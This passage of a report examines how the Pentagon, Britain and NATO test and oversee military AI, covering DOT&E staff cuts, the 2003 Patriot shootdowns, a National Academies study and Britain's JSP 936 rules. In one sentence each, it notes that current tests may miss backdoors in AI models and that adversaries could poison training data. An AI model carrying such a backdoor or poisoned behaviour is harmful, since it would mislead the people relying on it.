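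Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and seven had taken steps towards carrying out oversight. Some lacked the tools or information to do more. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where many of the most dangerous systems would run. The Air Force said that it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

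GAO did not choose the ten cases to be representative, so the finding that three of the ten were unsure about monitoring can't be used to estimate how many of the 378 uses have the same problem. Respondents also had some reason to make their answers sound good, because they were describing their own programmes.

### Unclear duties and uncounted staff

Some of these problems are older than the recent staff cuts. In a November 2024 evaluation of AI governance at the CDAO, the DoD Inspector General found that the directive meant to define the office's role was more than two years late. The deputy secretary had set a deadline of 1 June 2022, but in June 2024 the directive was still a draft, as were the accompanying instruction and the plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy.

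Officials blamed the lack of policy on the coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff in the office that publishes policy. The CDAO and the chief information officer's staff both said it had caused confusion about the CDAO's responsibilities. Such confusion can keep bad test results from reaching people who can act on them. A tester who finds a model unreliable may not know which office can withdraw it, and two offices may each assume the other is dealing with the problem.

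The inspector general had also planned to examine how the CDAO bought and developed AI, but dropped that part to concentrate on the missing policy. The audit therefore provided no evidence about whether the purchases were sound.

The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It sent the inspector general a newly approved plan for the strategy, which resolved one of them, and said it was issuing the instruction. GAO cites the directive in its October 2026 review, so the department eventually finished it.

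GAO found in an audit that ended in December 2023 that the department also could not fully identify its AI workforce. The department had defined AI work roles but had not entered them in its personnel systems, or made anyone responsible for doing so. DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce* reports that the department partially agreed with GAO's recommendations but objected that GAO had confused work roles with occupations. An occupation alone doesn't show whether someone works on AI, since one computer scientist may maintain payroll software while another tests target-recognition models. GAO denied confusing the two and said the department had not explained its objection.

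In August 2024 the department said it would finish coding the roles by September 2026 but needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. A year later, it had given GAO no further information, and GAO still listed its workforce recommendations as open in May 2026. Without these codes, a personnel chief who counts the computer scientists who took a buyout can't tell how many of them knew how to test a model.

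### The CDAO's move in August 2025

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of his memo, the move was meant to deliver AI faster, connect research more closely with deployment, and settle who would look after and pay for the department's main AI platforms.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the CDAO's predecessor, thought the move would sideline the office. He said that, whatever the intention, moving an organisation away from the deputy secretary signalled to the force that "This isn't a priority." His concern has a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the Pentagon buy commercial technology. The unit once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said this had limited its influence. Congress later required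 its director to report directly to the secretary.

Supporters replied that the CDAO would now be part of an organisation that could take AI from the laboratory to the battlefield. Some later events support this view. GenAI.mil launched four months after the move, and in March 2026 Feinberg gave the CDAO oversight of Maven. The department is unlikely to have given such a large programme to an office it wanted to sideline. But nobody can tell how much of this would have happened under the old arrangement.

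The move may have affected adoption and evaluation differently. The CDAO gained major projects while its Responsible AI Division was without most of its staff. The CDAO's head also no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary. A warning about an unreliable model now goes first to Under Secretary Emil Michael. He may be able to get a fault fixed quickly, since the department's engineers report to him, but he is also responsible for removing barriers to adoption, which gives him more reason than a neutral superior to hope that the fault is minor.

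The reorganisation can't explain the council's failure to meet, because the gap began months earlier and ended in the month of the move.

### The cut to DOT&E

Three months before the CDAO moved, Hegseth cut DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing. His order of 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He put its senior executives on leave immediately. Other dismissed civilians were to receive notice within seven days and then go on leave, and contractor support was to end in the same week, which left very little time for anyone to hand over what they knew.

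Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the cut would return DOT&E to the role Congress intended and show greater trust in the armed services. A former senior official told DefenseScoop that the memo didn't explain who had done the review, why 30 was the right number or where the savings estimate came from.

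GAO counts 89 authorised civilian posts at the office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, so the cut was about two thirds at first and about half after some posts were restored. Cutting the original 59 posts would save $300 million a year only if each cost about $5 million, so most of the saving must have come from contractors and other spending. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that nearly 100 civilian posts were cut, which doesn't match GAO's table.

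Cutting DOT&E weakened the outside check on operational tests, which the armed services' own test organisations still run. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former officials said the change could speed up fielding but put independent oversight at risk. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop was particularly worried about AI testing and thought the cuts might also delay programmes.

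#### A shorter list of programmes

On 7 August 2025, DOT&E removed nearly 100 of the 251 programmes on its oversight list, according to a letter to Hegseth from Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, puts the new total at 152. GAO counted 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO's 2025 figure includes programmes overseen only for live-fire testing, which checks how well weapons destroy targets and how well vehicles and crews survive attack, whereas POGO counts only operational testing.

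The shorter list made up for much of the cut in staff. In 2024 there were about three programmes for each authorised civilian post. Dividing the 2025 list by the January 2026 staff gives just under four. But this comparison leaves out the lost contractors and the difference between an experienced specialist and a replacement. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

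DOT&E explains in its latest annual report that it reviewed the list against set criteria. A programme qualifies if it is expensive enough, attracts strong interest from Congress or the department, or provides a critical military capability. The office merged some entries and kept others only for live-fire testing. Removing a programme can be sensible if testers have little left to learn about it.

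One example makes that hard to judge. In July 2025 DOT&E stopped overseeing a chemical-agent detector because its development had stabilised. Yet the same report says the programme still had to finish retesting its software and hardware upgrades, and that an accurate evaluation was not yet possible. The detector isn't described as an AI system, but engineers had changed its detection algorithms to reduce false alarms, and algorithm changes are a common reason to retest AI.

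The lawmakers complained that Hegseth had given no analysis to justify the removals. They were particularly concerned about several missile-warning and space programmes. Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the letter because the department does not discuss correspondence with Congress.

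AI software can easily fall below the cost threshold, even if many people rely on it. DOT&E would then oversee it only if someone decided it was important enough. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) explains that the office's formal mandate also excludes programmes on the Pentagon's middle-tier pathway, a fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid some tests.

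#### Lost access to test data

DOT&E kept much of its test data in a repository run by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses. When work on a support contract stopped, the office's access to data was disrupted for about two months, and staff could not readily use old test results to judge a new version of a system. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own repository.

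Outsiders also now find it harder to see what testers learned. POGO reports that DOT&E removed links to annual reports going back 25 years, and that its oversight lists became less accessible. POGO has put copies online.

Congress asked DOT&E to report, within 60 days of the 2026 spending act becoming law, on how the reorganisation had affected testing. Military Times found that the office had not submitted the report by May 2026. GAO noted in June that DOT&E was analysing its workforce and workload in response to an inquiry from Congress.

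### AI in DOT&E's latest annual report

DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025, published in March 2026, contains little about how well particular AI systems work and has no separate entry for Maven. DOT&E says the department needs more expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risks of AI-enabled systems, and that the department's cyber test teams need to learn more about how attackers and defenders use AI. DOT&E plans to study the department's whole testing workforce to find out what expertise is missing after the recent cuts.

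DOT&E also wants to assess operators' workload, fatigue and frustration as the military uses more AI. It would often do this through surveys, which may be the only way to detect these problems. These assessments could show whether analysts are too busy to question a model's output. They require staff who can design surveys and observe the system in use.

A staff shortage had already affected at least one test. In August 2025 a Pentagon test organisation carried out a cyber assessment of the department's Microsoft-based office software for sensitive unclassified work. DOT&E could not send anyone to observe it and planned to read the report instead. Someone who only reads the report can check the results but may not learn whether testers skipped an awkward attack or helped a confused user.

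The report also contains evidence that the office coped with the cut. The office judged 16 of 26 tests fully adequate, a share similar to that of the previous nine years. But about two thirds of the fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, came before the cut.

Operational tests found serious problems in the systems they covered. DOT&E could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems during the year and rated four of them (36%) fully effective in operation, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to show that weapons are getting worse, but the results do show that developers and buyers can take a system a long way before independent evaluators find that it can't do its whole job. In ten of the office's 28 system evaluations, early testing had not produced enough data for a full assessment.

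### What Congress ordered for 2026

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provided for a new facility and two new bodies that could restore some of this capacity. The facility is a testing sandbox, an isolated environment where staff can try AI systems without endangering live networks. The bodies are a team from several offices to evaluate AI models and a governance subcommittee to settle who is accountable for overseeing AI.

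Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had not established the sandbox, the team or the subcommittee, and that all three deadlines had passed. They appear to be the only public source for this, and the department does not appear to have responded. No public sign has emerged since then that any of the three existed by early December 2026, though any of them could exist without an announcement.

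The CDAO uses what it calls policy "sandboxes", in which officials from several agencies compare a use of AI with existing policy and look for gaps, risks and problems with safety or performance. This can reveal that no rule covers a chatbot's mistakes, but officials would have to run the chatbot to find out how many it makes.

The evaluation team would probably help most, if the department could staff it. A sandbox would be of limited use without people to design the tests. New models are supposed to reach users within 30 days, and a permanent team could keep its test questions and earlier results ready for each release. The subcommittee could name the office that must act on the team's results, which President Trump's June memorandum did not do.

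The act also directed the department to establish a defence AI institute at a university. Kane and Chaudhry welcome this but point out that the institute's mandate is mainly to do research and develop the workforce. The institute could train the evaluators the Pentagon lacks, but it would not be a permanent centre for testing the Pentagon's models.

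## Expert studies and testimony

Besides relying on its testing offices, the Pentagon convenes panels after accidents and pays outside scientists for studies. Congress also questions experts at hearings. These experts' advice can improve a system only if it reaches someone who can change the software, the training or the budget.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve before it fires, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The 2003 version was far simpler than today's AI, but its crews had to decide in seconds whether to believe the software's classification.

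During the invasion of Iraq, the software of a Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, and the battery shot the plane down. Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they ordered units to put their launchers on standby but to leave the software in automatic mode.

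Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this precaution failed. Electromagnetic interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the software was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18. The two shootdowns killed three aircrew.

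American Patriot units attacked 11 targets in the war, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defence, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, or roughly one mistaken attack for every 20,000 flights. Someone who saw only the second rate might have thought Patriot extremely safe. The two rates differ so much because coalition flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

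#### What earlier tests had shown

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led its review of the shootdowns and later examined two decades of Patriot assessments. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying objects. *Myths of Automation, Part 2* (Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw, 2014) traces these tests back to the 1980s. Software upgrades didn't fully fix the problem, and operators' training and procedures didn't cover it. The Army assumed that crews would catch the errors but never tested whether they could.

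The Army's human-factors specialists missed the danger too. Patriot's operators had gradually become supervisors of an automated system, but the specialists still mostly assessed displays and symbols and asked users for their opinions. New users often couldn't say what was wrong because, as Hawley puts it, they "don't know what they don't know". When tests did reveal human errors, officials usually called them isolated training problems to fix later, and never fixed most of them.

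The Defense Science Board also found that the device aircraft used to identify themselves as friendly, by answering a coded radio query, "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that this had never led to a robust repair. Batteries also had poor links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters, so crews often had little information with which to challenge the software.

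#### Why crews trusted the automatic mode

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are harder to identify. Crews therefore had guidance not to use the automatic mode when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to control each step of the response. Patriot seemed to do well against Iraq's Scud missiles and shot down no friendly aircraft, though there were anecdotal reports of near misses. Afterwards the Army cut training and used less experienced crews. One officer later told the laboratory's researchers that the Army had thought automation didn't require well-trained people.

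By 2003, Patriot's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". Crews practised set drills, and their superiors discouraged them from challenging the machine. Hawley puts more blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier than on the crews, who did what the Army had taught them.

Their trust had some basis in Patriot's success against ballistic missiles, but that success was not evidence that the system could tell missiles from friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board judged that eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. The coalition also feared chemical warheads, and a crew that hesitated over a real missile could have let one through.

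The board's public summary does not go as far as Kane and Chaudhry, who say operators had no way to question the system. The board found that the displays, software and operating rules suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Army's inquiry concluded that the officer at battalion headquarters had enough evidence to stop the second interceptor after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this conclusion reflected hindsight bias.

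#### The warning from 1992

In 1992, while working on a project for the Army's air defence school, Hawley concluded that Patriot's automatic mode would lead to trouble. He told the people who developed the system and its training, and summarised the research in an unpublished paper, but persuaded nobody. He returned to the subject in a 1994 Army report, *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*.

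After the shootdowns, Hawley gave the 1992 paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A technical specialist on the investigating team told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. This account is Hawley's own, and he has an interest in having been right. But the Defense Science Board, on which he did not sit, also concluded that Patriot was too automatic and its operators too trusting. Before 2003, the Army could set 11 years without a shootdown against his warning. The error had few chances to occur in those years, however, because Patriot had not been used in another war with ballistic missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

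#### What the Army changed

The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added oversight of firing decisions, taught operators how to query the software's classifications and included incidents like those of 2003 in their training. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not substantially longer and that crews still changed jobs before becoming truly proficient.

The same problems had already reappeared in an operational test of new software, which the Army had developed partly to fix the faults seen in Iraq. Friendly-fire errors were still "all-too-frequent". The crews were also poorly trained for the test, so evaluators couldn't easily separate the software's faults from the crews' lack of skill. The organisers rewrote some events to work around the crews' weaknesses. According to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly did not address the human problems. Armed Forces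 Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) quotes the then director of DOT&E as concluding from a more recent test that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

### The National Academies' study of AI testing

The Air Force commissioned its study before an accident. It asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how its methods of testing AI compared with industry's, how AI could fail in operations or under cyberattack, and what research might help. Federal News Network reported that the original questions were fairly narrow. The Academies' committee decided it couldn't answer them without also examining how the Air Force buys AI.

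At a workshop in June 2022, testers described how little experience they had with AI. *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (National Academies, 2023) records one squadron's representative saying that his squadron was only getting started. His organisation worked for fees and needed a contract before it could hire people to solve a problem, which makes it hard to build expertise before a programme needs it. Jack Shanahan, a committee member and former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, noted that even terms such as "false positives" were new to many people in Air Force testing.

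The testers also said that they can't see what an algorithm is doing unless developers build in ways to record it. Adding them later might change how the software runs, so the Air Force needs to ask for them during design.

The participants had not settled how good an AI system must be. One tester suggested comparing it with whatever the Air Force already used, which would at least show whether the new system was an improvement. A co-chair of the workshop worried about relying only on written requirements, because testers might reject a system that missed a requirement but did something else surprisingly well.

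#### Findings and recommendations

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (September 2023) found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for buying, testing and maintaining AI. Individual projects had improvised their own methods, which mostly followed sound commercial practice but were inconsistent and would not scale.

The traditional sequence of developmental and then operational testing also made little sense for models that keep changing after deployment. Developers of self-driving cars collect data from cars on the road, find where a model has gone wrong, retrain it and test it again. The National Academies wanted the Air Force to do something similar, but warned that commercial tools often depend on a fast, constant internet connection, which units may not have in a war.

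The committee found no standard measures of how well people and AI work together, and no metrics for the harm a language model's hallucinations would do in a particular job. It also warned that current tests may not detect a backdoor. The Pentagon later raised the same danger in its dispute with Anthropic, but the committee described it as a weakness of AI models in general.

The National Academies committee's main recommendation was that the Department of the Air Force appoint a general or senior civilian as an AI testing "champion", with money, relevant expertise and authority over all the test organisations. Nobody below the secretary and the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces had the authority to change AI testing across the whole department. In 2022 the Air Force had given the commander of a test group a second job as chief of AI testing, but the committee thought that post too weak.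 It also advised against making the champion's job a second role for the Air Force's data and AI chief.

The committee also recommended a permanent red team to attack AI systems and find their weaknesses, and career-long tracking of people who know how to test AI. The Academies' news release, *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023), summarises the advice as "immediate and sustained investments".

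#### The committee's interests

May Casterline, a co-chair, worked for NVIDIA, whose chips run much of the world's AI. NVIDIA also supplied diagrams for the testing chapter. In that chapter, the committee recommended spending on simulation and synthetic data, areas where NVIDIA sells products. Shanahan used to run the AI centre whose testing group the committee credited with recent progress.

These ties are a reason to look carefully at the spending advice. But the committee said it knew of no off-the-shelf commercial product that met the Air Force's needs, which vendors would not want a customer to hear. NVIDIA also had little to gain from the appointment of a testing champion. A panel with no connections to industry or the Pentagon would have had fewer conflicts of interest, but probably also less knowledge of how companies test AI and why the Air Force found this testing hard.

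#### What had changed by 2026

The clearest progress was in written guidance. The committee had found that DOT&E had no formal Pentagon-wide guidance on testing AI. The Pentagon has since partly addressed this with its operational-test manual and the Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing, though neither sets binding rules for testing generative AI. The study may have encouraged this work but can't be the only reason for it, because the CDAO was already drafting guidance in 2023 and the committee expected DOT&E to build on it.

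Other recommendations did worse. The committee wanted the Air Force to link AI purchases to JCIDS requirements where possible, but the Pentagon has since abolished JCIDS. Tracking people with testing skills would be difficult because the department hasn't finished identifying its AI workforce. The committee had expected DOT&E to spread good methods, but the office lost about half its civilian posts.

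Shanahan said in April 2025 that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. As a member of the committee, he had a stake in its advice, but later GAO findings support his view.

It is unclear whether the Air Force ever appointed a testing champion with the recommended powers. In the Department of the Air Force's 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink states that his priority is rapid delivery and tells every leader to "champion" the move from deliberate experimentation to use across the whole organisation. Leaders can do this without any authority over testing.

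Measures of hallucination have improved since 2023. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better. But the committee most needed to know how often false answers would cause Air Force errors, such as sending the wrong part to an aircraft, and even an up-to-date score would not measure that.

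### Testimony to Congress

At hearings, experts can speak directly to the people who write the Pentagon's budget. In April 2023 a Senate Armed Services subcommittee heard from Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and Josh Lospinoso, head of the defence technology company Shift5. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, and none of the three thought a pause was practical. Palantir would have had a commercial reason to oppose one. RAND works for the Pentagon but doesn't sell AI, and Matheny objected that an international pause would be very hard to verify. Testing a model could not have settled that objection, because it was about politics and monitoring.

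Lospinoso also warned that adversaries could steal military AI or poison its training data. His company, Shift5, sells cybersecurity for military vehicles and aircraft, so he had something to gain if senators took the threat seriously. But the National Academies' committee, which had no stake in Shift5's sales, described the same kind of attack a few months later.

That July, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, urged a House Armed Services subcommittee to make better use of the Pentagon's data. Scale, which prepared training data for AI developers, announced in February 2024 that the CDAO had hired it to develop tests for language models. Scale had relevant experience, but some of its customers sold models in the market for which it was helping to design tests.

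Congress acted on AI security in December 2023, when it ordered the CDAO to create a programme that rewards outsiders for finding faults in AI models. This fits Lospinoso's warning, but many others were giving similar advice, so it is hard to attribute the programme to one hearing. The same is true of the sandbox and evaluation team that Congress ordered for 2026.

A committee hearing is a poor place to examine technical evidence. Each member usually has about five minutes, enough to ask an executive whether a product works but not to go through how the company tested it. Committees could get more from hearings by asking companies beforehand for a written account of the number of trials, the test conditions and the failures.

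### How expert warnings get lost

Some warnings stay secret. The Defense Science Board finished its Patriot inquiry in June 2004, but the full report is classified, and the public summary, dated January 2005, has only about three pages of findings. There is good reason for the secrecy, because an enemy could exploit a detailed account of what confuses Patriot. But an engineer working on another automated system without access to the full report can learn only that crews trusted Patriot too much, not which conditions caused the errors. Secrecy explains less well why Patriot's own operators didn't know, because the Army could have briefed them in a classified setting.

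Bad timing can be just as damaging. Hawley gave his warning a year after a war in which Patriot appeared to have triumphed. The National Academies' study came out before the Pentagon gave chatbots to its whole workforce, but it may still have been too late. A tester at the 2022 workshop said the department usually took two or three years to accept, fund and explore a new idea. At that pace, the Air Force would have started on the committee's advice in late 2025 or 2026, after the Pentagon had cut its testing staff and made speed a priority.

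Warnings also need to reach someone who is required to respond. When Army evaluators found a fault in Patriot's equipment, the programme manager had to produce a "get well" plan before the Army would release the system, and the evaluators monitored the plan. If the fault was in training, they could inform the commands responsible but had no authority to demand a plan, or even an acknowledgement. Hawley thought this was why only some test findings led to lasting improvements.

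Decision makers may also discount experts who stand to benefit from their own advice. The Defense Science Board's Patriot panel included people from defence companies, and its government adviser came from the Army office that managed Patriot. He gave five of the seven briefings at the panel's first meeting. These connections did not stop the panel from criticising Patriot's basic operating philosophy.

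Advocates of more testing have interests as well. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent testing, and suggest that MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute could do it. The Patriot panel had a co-chair from Lincoln Laboratory, and the National Academies' workshop had one from the Software Engineering Institute. Few organisations have both the expertise and the security clearances for this work, so the government will often have to take advice from people whose employers could benefit. It can at least publish their affiliations, as the panel and the workshop did.

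#### Weapon Safe

One piece of advice about Patriot did change the system. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how operators could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question reached Hawley, and that October Hawley's team recommended giving operators more effective control.

The Army then added a setting called Weapon Safe, which makes Patriot wait for an operator's explicit consent before it fires. Crews had tried to get the same protection by putting their launchers on standby, but that workaround failed before the F/A-18 shootdown. According to Armed Forces Journal, the new setting has the same effect as standby without the drawback.

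Vane had asked for the advice, so the team already had someone willing to listen. When he left, his successor kept the project going. The team had also recommended a change that crews already wanted and engineers could build into the equipment.

The same team had less success with training. It ran a demonstration in which expert operators coached soldiers through difficult cases, with good results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the new teaching method, which the team considered more important.

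## Britain and NATO

American allies buy much of their military AI from American companies, often after the Pentagon has used the product. An ally can write its own rules about the evidence it requires for a system, or it can treat the Pentagon's experience as a reason to buy. Britain has mainly written its own rules, in a detailed rulebook. NATO relied on the Pentagon's experience in 2025, when it bought its own version of Palantir's Maven Smart System. The two approaches overlap, because Britain belongs to NATO and also buys from Palantir, but they give the buyer different kinds of evidence.

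### Who signs for a British system

The Ministry of Defence sets out its rules on AI in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. They apply to uses ranging from personnel chatbots to target recognition, but not to low-risk office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot.

Every project begins with an ethical risk assessment, which covers issues such as reliability, bias and human responsibility. The team rates the risk on a five-step scale, and the rating determines who must approve the project. The armed service or agency running the project can approve minor and moderate risks, while major risks go to a central body such as the ministry's investment committee. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Even a cheap program can therefore need approval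 from the top of the ministry if its mistakes could do enough harm. In the United States, by contrast, inexpensive software can easily stay off DOT&E's oversight list.

The rating can understate the risk, though. The ministry recommends basing the level of approval on the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. If a targeting program gets 10% of its identifications wrong, and the team assumes that human reviewers will catch nine in ten of those errors, the residual error rate is 1%. If hurried reviewers catch only half, the actual rate is 5%, but someone too junior to approve a risk of that size may already have approved the project.

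Each major part of the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that its projects have proper checks. Each part's board sends the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can inspect. When a system moves from developers to an operational unit, the unit's senior officer must understand and accept the risk. If the AI was made abroad, that officer must also be satisfied that it meets British policy.

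### What a project has to show

The ministry uses "assurance" to mean arranging evidence into an argument that a system is dependable enough for its job. The argument starts from the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. For a system that detects trucks, the domain might be daylight images of open country from a particular camera.

The team must set performance targets for those conditions and meet them with confidence proportionate to the harm a failure could do. If the AI replaces people or older software, the team must consider whether the existing standard is still acceptable, which encourages it to establish a human baseline. It must also test unusual cases, show that the system behaves safely outside its design domain, and check after each update that old abilities still work. Someone has to monitor the system's performance once it is in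 use, and experts should check its output when it supports risky decisions.

The ministry also requires three separate sets of data: one to train the model, one for the developers' own tests, and one for an independent team to verify the results. This comes close to requiring that vendors' models be tested on held-out data. But it only recommends collecting the verification data separately, "where possible". A team could divide photographs of a single airbase into three sets and still meet the requirement.

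The Ministry of Defence requires the same confidence in vendors' AI products as in its own. If a company can't supply enough evidence, the ministry says its teams may have to do more checking themselves. They must not adopt the AI if too much uncertainty remains. These rules are stronger than most of the Pentagon's guidance on language models, but they contain no pass marks. The people responsible for each risk decide whether the evidence is adequate. This is reasonable for such different systems, but it depends heavily on those people's expertise.

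### Looking for a purchase that followed the rules

No public document appears to trace a named British purchase from risk rating through test results to approval. The nearest record of practice is the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), which predate the final rulebook. They mention briefings by the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, which were already trying to apply the rulebook. At the same meeting, officials warned that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets had to include training and technical assurance.

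The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) reviewed the first year. Seventeen organisations had named a senior officer, and several had updated their own policies. The ministry concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but it based this on the organisations' own statements and published no count of their AI systems, failed tests or rejected projects. The senior officers don't test or certify systems themselves, so having one in every organisation shows that somebody is responsible for the process but doesn't show that any particular model works.

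Outsiders also lack the detailed method for rating risk. The second part of JSP 936 is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of discussion cards on military AI ethics. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the difficulty of putting the first part into practice, but it does this by interpreting the requirements rather than following a purchase.

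Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the weaknesses of a targeting system, but a weaker reason to publish nothing about, say, a program that sorts job applications. One worked example of that kind would show whether teams collect the evidence or just fill in the forms. The ministry called the rulebook an "aiming point or ideal end state" when issuing it, and allowed teams that couldn't yet comply to plan how they would. Some early purchases may therefore have met only part of it.

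### What Parliament heard about expertise

Two parliamentary committees had doubts about the ministry's readiness. In 2023, a House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapons heard from 35 witnesses and received almost 70 written submissions. Witnesses said the ministry was weak at buying software and data, which AI depends on. *Proceed with caution* (2023), a summary by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes the committee's conclusion that the ministry's aspiration to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had "not lived up to reality". The committee also had not yet found the openness to challenge that the ministry claimed. Drone Wars UK gave evidence to the inquiry and opposes much military use of AI, but the conclusion it quotes is that of a cross-party committee.

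In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee reported that the ministry was short of AI specialists and that those it had could seldom influence decisions about what to buy, according to CSIS's summary in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). Hiring more specialists would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second. A ministry's tester could find that a model fails in fog, and the ministry could still buy it because nobody told the purchasing team.

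The government replied to the Lords in February 2024, nine months before it issued JSP 936, and to the Commons in April 2025. Its most candid answer came in October 2025, when the Ministry of Defence reported that senior officers' statements all listed the supply of qualified people as a challenge, and called it the most significant one. The Ministry also admitted that contract terms were inconsistent and that some of its organisations weren't yet mature enough to be "intelligent customers". The Lords' and Commons' criticisms evidently still applied, even after JSP 936 was issued.

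Britain's Ministry of Defence has begun training buyers with a package called "How to buy AI". It has also launched the AI Model Arena, which tests models on realistic military tasks and under attack instead of relying on fixed benchmarks. The arena could give British buyers their own evidence, but CSIS describes it as a pilot without permanent funding and says there is no set process for using its results to monitor systems after purchase. If the arena found that a model failed in fog, a unit using that model a year later might not be told.

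British defence purchasing is speeding up, and since April 2026 software and AI can go through a three-month fast track. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took 6.5 years on average to award. However, CSIS finds that the ministry has not turned its requirements for monitoring and retesting into standard contract terms. A buyer in a hurry may use existing terms and find out later that they do not require the vendor to supply the evidence JSP 936 calls for.

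### Britain's contracts with Palantir

The Ministry of Defence could have shown how it applies its rules in December 2025, when it gave Palantir a £240 million contract without competition. A competition would have let it compare rival products on the same data. The ministry may have had good reasons not to hold one, since replacing software that staff already use is expensive and their experience with it is evidence of how well it works. But the public can't check those reasons against the contract. British law requires departments to publish such contracts within 90 days or state why they are withholding them. Amin reports in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (2026) that the ministry did neither, and it later blamed an administrative error. No public document gives the purchase's risk rating or describes any tests Palantir had to pass.

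Palantir was also advising the ministry on how to buy software. In *Revealed*, Amin and Geoghegan (2026) describe documents they obtained about a review that the company led. Palantir's British head, Louis Mosley, presented the review to a defence minister in February 2026. It urged the ministry to cut paperwork, relax scrutiny of new deals and expand existing contracts without new competitions. The ministry rejected only one of the review's 35 recommendations outright, and later reported significant progress in carrying them out.

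Palantir's criticism of paperwork had some merit, given how long large contracts took, and the company knew the obstacles better than most outsiders. But a company that sells software to the ministry gains from less scrutiny whether or not its products work, so the ministry needed someone with no sales at stake to judge which checks were worth keeping. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, calculates that the British government as a whole has spent or committed at least £992 million with Palantir.

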